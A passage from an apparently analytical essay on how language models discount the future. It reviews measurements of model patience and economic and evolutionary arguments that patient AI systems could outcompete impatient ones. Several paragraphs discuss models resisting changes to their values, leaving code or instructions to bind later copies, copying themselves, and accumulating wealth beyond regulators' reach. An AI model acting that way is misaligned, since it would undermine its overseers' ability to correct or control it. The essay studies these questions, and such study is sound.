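The Qwen models appear several times more patient than people on the questionnaire, but less patient by their tipping points. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a tipping point for Qwen3-8B on only 8 of the 27 questions, so the tipping-point medians leave out many answers. When they asked Qwen3-4B to reason before answering, it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week. Under hyperbolic discounting, that choice would require a κ of at least 2.7 per day, about a thousand times the questionnaire's figure.

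A fitted curve doesn't predict choices over longer periods well either. With κ = 0.0025, $20,000 in six months is worth about $13,700 now and $100,000 in ten years is worth about $9,900, so Qwen3-4B should take the earlier payment. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered it this choice, it took the later payment 97% of the time. This may be partly because the model discounts large sums less steeply than small ones, as people tend to, but in that case no single κ describes it.

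Some models mostly responded to the order of the options. With no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% when it was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7 was much steadier, choosing it 96% and 92% of the time. GPT-5.4 responded sensibly to the amount, choosing the ten-year payment in 62.5% of cases at $100,000 and in every case at $300,000.

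Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave models a deadline. When it was one to five years away, only the six-month payment could arrive in time. The small Qwen model they studied most closely nearly always picked whichever option came first, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were right nearly every time. The researchers suspect that Claude was applying a crude rule, because its choices switched abruptly at a deadline of ten years. But the correct answer also switches there, so the switch is weak evidence that Opus 4.7 was applying one.

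Other studies also found answers that no ordinary discount could produce. *Artificial Finance* (2025) placed seven models at the patient end of a ranking of 53 countries, but four of the models had a δ, the weight a result keeps for each further period of delay, above 1. Taken literally, this means they valued a result more the later it came. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' fitted choices didn't follow the expected pattern, in which willingness to wait rises steadily with the reward and falls with the delay. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem outside choices about time, as no single utility function could reproduce models' estimates of how much a person would pay for things.

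### From answers to actions

Even perfectly consistent answers wouldn't settle how a model acts. Discounting money differs from discounting results. At an interest rate of 5%, someone who cares equally about every year should still prefer $1,000 now to $1,040 in a year, because the $1,000 will grow to $1,050. *EconEvals* (2025) asks models to choose on behalf of a user and converts their choices into an annual interest rate. A separate check tells the model which interest rate to use and tests whether it can do the calculation.

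A model asked to choose between payments doesn't receive the money, and may only be describing what a certain sort of person would choose. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later payments when prompted to think about the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer as a heroin patient. Real heroin patients discount delayed money about twice as steeply as other people, but when the model reasoned first, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 questions and explained that this would help its recovery. It also chose to wait 117 days for $54 rather than take the same amount immediately.

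Actions can mislead too. A model that plans only 15 steps ahead will look impatient, choosing S over L even if it gives every step equal weight. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by fitting a discount factor to models' actions in tasks with several steps, while allowing separately for limited planning and random choices. Such estimates should be better evidence of a discount that governs action than answers about money are, provided that the tasks are long enough to distinguish discounting from limited planning and randomness.

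Rios-Sialer and colleagues found some evidence of a mechanism in their small Qwen model, tracing short-term and long-term choices to a group of components in its middle and later layers. Adding a fixed pattern of numbers to one of those layers multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, though adding the pattern more strongly made the text worse. The model therefore seems to contain something that affects these choices and that developers can adjust from outside, but it is much more limited than a stored γ that the model applies to everything it does.

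A model that acted on a hyperbolic discount and could bind its later choices would have a reason to make its later selves keep measuring delays from today's date, so that they kept to its plans. At κ = 0.0025 per day, the half-life of a reward's value would then grow from 400 days today to about 11 years a decade from now. A model that keeps no memory between conversations could do this only by leaving something behind, such as instructions or code that its later copies would run.

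The published curves don't show that any model is in this position. The questions count every delay from the present, so they don't test whether a model would change its mind as the dates approached. A hyperbolic curve could also come from an uncertain risk of not being paid, which gives an agent no reason to bind itself. Economists treat preference reversals as the mark of present bias, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that economists often take demand for ways to commit as a sign that people foresee their reversals. Researchers could test a language model for both by offering it the same two payments on different dates, and then a chance to commit in advance.

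No study described here tested whether a model would keep or change its own discount rate. The closest is an experiment by Mazeika and colleagues on preferences in general. For pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook, they described a future in which the model's preference had reversed and measured how much the model liked that future. The larger the model, the more it disliked futures that reversed its strong preferences. This fits the argument that an agent judges a change by its present goal. But the models only compared descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues stress that the results don't show models actively resisting changes to their values.

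In a direct test, experimenters would give a model a long task and let it choose how patient its later self will be, perhaps by selecting the strength of an adjustment like the one Rios-Sialer and colleagues used. They would first have to measure the model's discount from its actions and check that rewording or reordering the options didn't change it. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the model was protecting a discount or picking the first setting on the list.

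## Whether patient systems would replace impatient ones

Even if no agent removed its own discount, patient agents could still replace impatient ones by outperforming them. The first commenter in the LessWrong thread fell back on this argument but couldn't state it clearly, because it depends on who can rewrite an AI's goals or replace it with another system. The commenter feared that competition would drive these changes and push everyone towards a result nobody wants, a process the forum calls Moloch.

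The measure of success depends on the selection process. Markets favour agents whose wealth grows, reproduction favours agents with many descendants, and developers and customers favour the systems they want to use or buy.

### Wealth

Suppose two investors start with equal fortunes and earn the same return. Both have logarithmic utility, which means that doubling their spending in any period always adds the same amount of utility. The best plan for such an investor is to spend a share 1 − γ of its wealth in each period and keep the rest. If one unit of savings grows to $R$ units in a period, wealth follows

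$$W_{t+1} = \gamma R\, W_t$$

If a patient system has a discount factor of 0.99 and an impatient one has 0.90, the ratio of the patient system's wealth to the impatient one's is multiplied by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, every period, whatever the return is. If they start with equal wealth, the ratio is about 117 to 1 after 50 periods.

The impatient investor has made no mistake by its own standard. It spends ten times as much as the patient investor at first, and more in each of the first 25 periods. But by period 50 it can buy very little, so it has almost no influence on what the economy produces.

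Under logarithmic utility, patient systems would replace impatient ones fairly gradually. If the AIs instead valued every paperclip equally, then at a return of 5%, one with γ = 0.9 would turn its whole fortune into paperclips at once and have nothing left to invest. One with γ = 0.99 would invest everything, because the return exceeds its discount rate.

At an interest rate of 5%, the patient logarithmic investor's fortune grows by about 4% a period and the impatient one's shrinks by 5.5%. Hayashi describes this split as typical of the standard model of saving. At a constant interest rate, some households' wealth falls towards zero or subsistence while others' grows without limit. If the interest rate falls as capital accumulates, eventually only the most patient household can maintain its fortune. If that household has γ = 0.99, it does so at an interest rate of about 1%, at which an investor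 with γ = 0.9 loses 9% of its wealth every period.

Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that an economy with two levels of patience would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker's *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980) confirmed a version of this in which the most patient household ends up owning all the capital. The other households can't borrow against their future wages, so they still have those wages to live on.

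They lose even this protection in what economists call complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event and on their own future wages. *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that discount factors and beliefs entirely determine who survives in such markets. One consequence, summarised in *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015), is that a more impatient person's consumption almost surely vanishes, however quickly that person learns.

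An AI that predicts the world better could still lose out to a more patient one that predicts it somewhat worse. Suppose the two investors also bet on a fair coin in every period, dividing their savings between heads and tails according to how likely they think each is. The impatient investor correctly gives each a 50% chance. If the patient one always gives heads a 70% chance, it still gains on the other by about 0.8% per toss on average, but at 75% it falls behind by almost 5% per toss.

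Blume and Easley show that these results may fail when markets are incomplete, as real ones are. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin find that less patient agents can also hold capital in the long run in an economy where new agents keep arriving with no wealth. Selection is slow when agents differ only a little. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, it takes about 470 periods to reach a ratio of 117 to 1.

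### Reproduction

Selection among programs that copied themselves would be closer to biological selection. Suppose program A replaces itself with two copies every month, while program B waits two months and then replaces itself with three. After ten months there are 1,024 copies descended from A and 243 descended from B. B would have to make four copies each time to keep up. A copy made a month later is therefore worth half as much under selection.

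Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, derive the general rule. Let $x_\tau$ be the expected number of offspring at age τ, $S$ the chance of surviving each period, and φ the factor by which the population grows per period. If each individual's risks are independent of everyone else's, selection favours behaviour that maximises

$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{T} \left(\frac{S}{\varphi}\right)^{\tau-1} x_\tau$$

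This is an exponential discount at a rate equal to population growth plus mortality. For the two programs, $S$ is 1 and φ is 2, which gives the factor of one half. If someone deleted half of all copies every month, A's numbers would stop growing, but B would fall behind just as fast, because its copies would often be deleted while they waited.

Rapid copying can favour a short discount half-life. In a population that doubles every month without deaths, selection favours a half-life of one month for making copies. But a program with no discount that wanted as many descendants as possible in ten years would also copy itself early, because it could work out that early copies multiply. Selection acts on what programs do, so it would not favour one of these programs over the other while they behave the same way.

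Biologists and economists have tried to derive human patience in this way. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, considers a mother who gives something up so that her daughter will benefit a generation later, on reaching the mother's current age. The daughter carries only half of her mother's genes, so the benefit must be twice the sacrifice. With a generation of 28.9 years and no population growth, this gives a discount rate of (ln 2)/28.9, or about 2.4% a year. Rogers thought this agreed reasonably well with long-term interest rates.

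Robson and Szentes (2008), commenting on Rogers under the same title, *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, accept the basic approach but reject the prediction. A mother could save for a newborn daughter until the daughter reaches the mother's current age, which takes 20 years if the mother is 20 and 30 years if she is 30. Each saving decision would need a different interest rate to balance, so most such transfers won't happen. Rogers's measure of an offspring's value also treats all offspring as identical, although those who inherit more are more likely to survive.

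The halving for relatedness between parent and child wouldn't apply to software, because an exact copy shares all of its parent's code. Rogers's formula would then give a discount rate equal to the population's growth rate.

Rogers also expects discounting to vary with age. A 20-year-old woman should discount at about 5.9% a year over the next five years and more slowly after that. The rate depends mostly on her age when a benefit arrives, so it works like an anchored discount and doesn't make her change her mind as the benefit approaches. How the rate varies with age depends on the life cycle assumed in the model. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* predicts a U-shaped pattern, with the lowest rates in the middle of life, whereas Rogers predicts that young adults discount fastest.

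### When selection favours impatience

Human discount rates look too high for the simple rule. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates as high as 12 to 20% a year, although mortality among hunter-gatherers was about 1 to 4% and long-run population growth was close to zero. They suggest that shared risks, such as epidemics and droughts, explain the difference.

Suppose everyone survives in nine years out of ten, and 90% of people die in the tenth, whatever their age. To hold steady over the long run, the population has to grow at a continuous rate of about 23% a year before counting these disasters. Someone who delays having children falls behind at that rate, and the delay gives no advantage in a disaster because it hits every family line equally. Selection therefore favours a discount rate of about 23%, well above the average mortality of about 9% a year. AI systems could face shared risks like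 this if a regulator could shut them all down at once or they all had the same security flaw.

Threats can also make impatience an advantage. Levine and colleagues imagine farmers, who invest grain to produce more, and sheriffs, who demand a payment and punish farmers who refuse. The punishment comes later than the payment, so an impatient farmer fears it less. The sheriff can see how patient a farmer is and demands less from an impatient one.

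If output grows with the cube root of investment, a farmer with a discount factor of 0.5 gains 88% as much from investing as a fully patient farmer, but hands over only 35% as much to a sheriff. If grain that a sheriff invests in punishment also destroys twice as much as a farmer could produce with it, impatient farmers do better when sheriffs make up more than about 4% of the population. Levine and colleagues prove that patient and impatient farmers can coexist indefinitely under suitable conditions, while sheriffs always evolve towards patience. Impatience protects farmers from sheriffs in the same way that it makes an AI hard to coerce with a distant shutdown, and this protection also depends on others being able to see the discount.

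Stefanski and Trew (2023), in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, argue that people have become more patient over seven centuries. In their model, children are a form of saving, so patient parents have more of them, and the children inherit their parents' discount factor. Global real interest rates fell from about 11 or 12% in the fourteenth century to 2 or 3% today, and this selection explains most of the fall in their simulations. But nobody measured the patience of medieval families, so Stefanski and Trew rely on modern surveys for how much patience varies and how it is linked to family size. Their result shows that selection could explain the fall, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

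### Developers and customers

Developers regularly retire one model and release another, and they keep the designs that customers will pay for, so one AI system can replace another without owning anything or copying itself. Outer optimisers can select designs in a similar way during training, but in this case people compare finished products.

In 2026 many of these customers want systems that can carry out long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this ability with a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR's estimates for the best models rose from minutes in 2023 to many hours in 2026. This rise shows what developers have managed to build and is only indirect evidence of what customers want, but developers would hardly have put so much work into long tasks if they saw no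 demand for them.

METR's time horizon measures whether a model can finish a task, not how much it values the distant future. A model with no discount would have a short horizon if it kept making mistakes. A model may also work much faster than a person. If it takes 20 minutes to finish a task that would take a person eight hours, a discount with a half-life of one day reduces the value of the result by only about 1%.

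An impatient agent can also do slow work if it gets rewards along the way. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, and an agent that turns it down can earn 0.5 units per step elsewhere:

| Discount factor | 100 units at the end of the job | 1 unit at every step of the job | 0.5 units per step elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 37 | 63 | 32 |

The patient agent accepts the long job whether the payment comes at the end or in stages, while the impatient one accepts it only if the payment comes in stages.

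As with MONA, paying in stages requires someone who can judge each stage. Judging progress is harder in drug research than in programming, where a customer can run tests every week. Demand for long projects therefore puts some pressure on developers to build patient systems, and that pressure should be strongest where progress is hard to judge.

### Who owns the resources

The wealth argument assumes that each agent keeps its earnings and reinvests them according to its own γ. An AI working for a company normally hands its earnings to the company. If the company gives two AIs the same budget in every period, neither can increase its budget by saving, however long they run. Competition may still favour patient companies, but a patient company can save its profits and employ impatient AIs, rewarding them in stages.

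Selection by reproduction requires programs that copy themselves and pass their discount rates on to the copies. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, selection among copied learners changed how they behaved, but the experimenters' procedure did the copying. It is still conjecture that AIs will accumulate wealth for their own purposes, that they will multiply freely for long enough for selection to shape their discount rates, or that a system needs a patient goal to do long tasks well. It is well established that developers replace models often and that newer models can complete longer tasks. The mathematics of wealth and reproduction is also sound, but only for agents that meet its assumptions.

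Even where patience is profitable, operators or the law can limit it. Lorries without speed limiters would deliver goods sooner, but they can't replace slower ones where the law requires limiters on all lorries. A limit on patience would be harder to enforce, because an inspector can't directly measure a trained model's discount rate.

A few exceptions could also undo it if AIs could own wealth. Suppose almost every investor has γ = 0.9, and one with γ = 0.99 starts with a thousandth of the others' combined wealth. After 24 periods it has about a hundredth as much as they do, and after 73 it has overtaken them. A regulator that noticed in time could stop the patient investor's share from growing by taking an extra 9% of its wealth every period.
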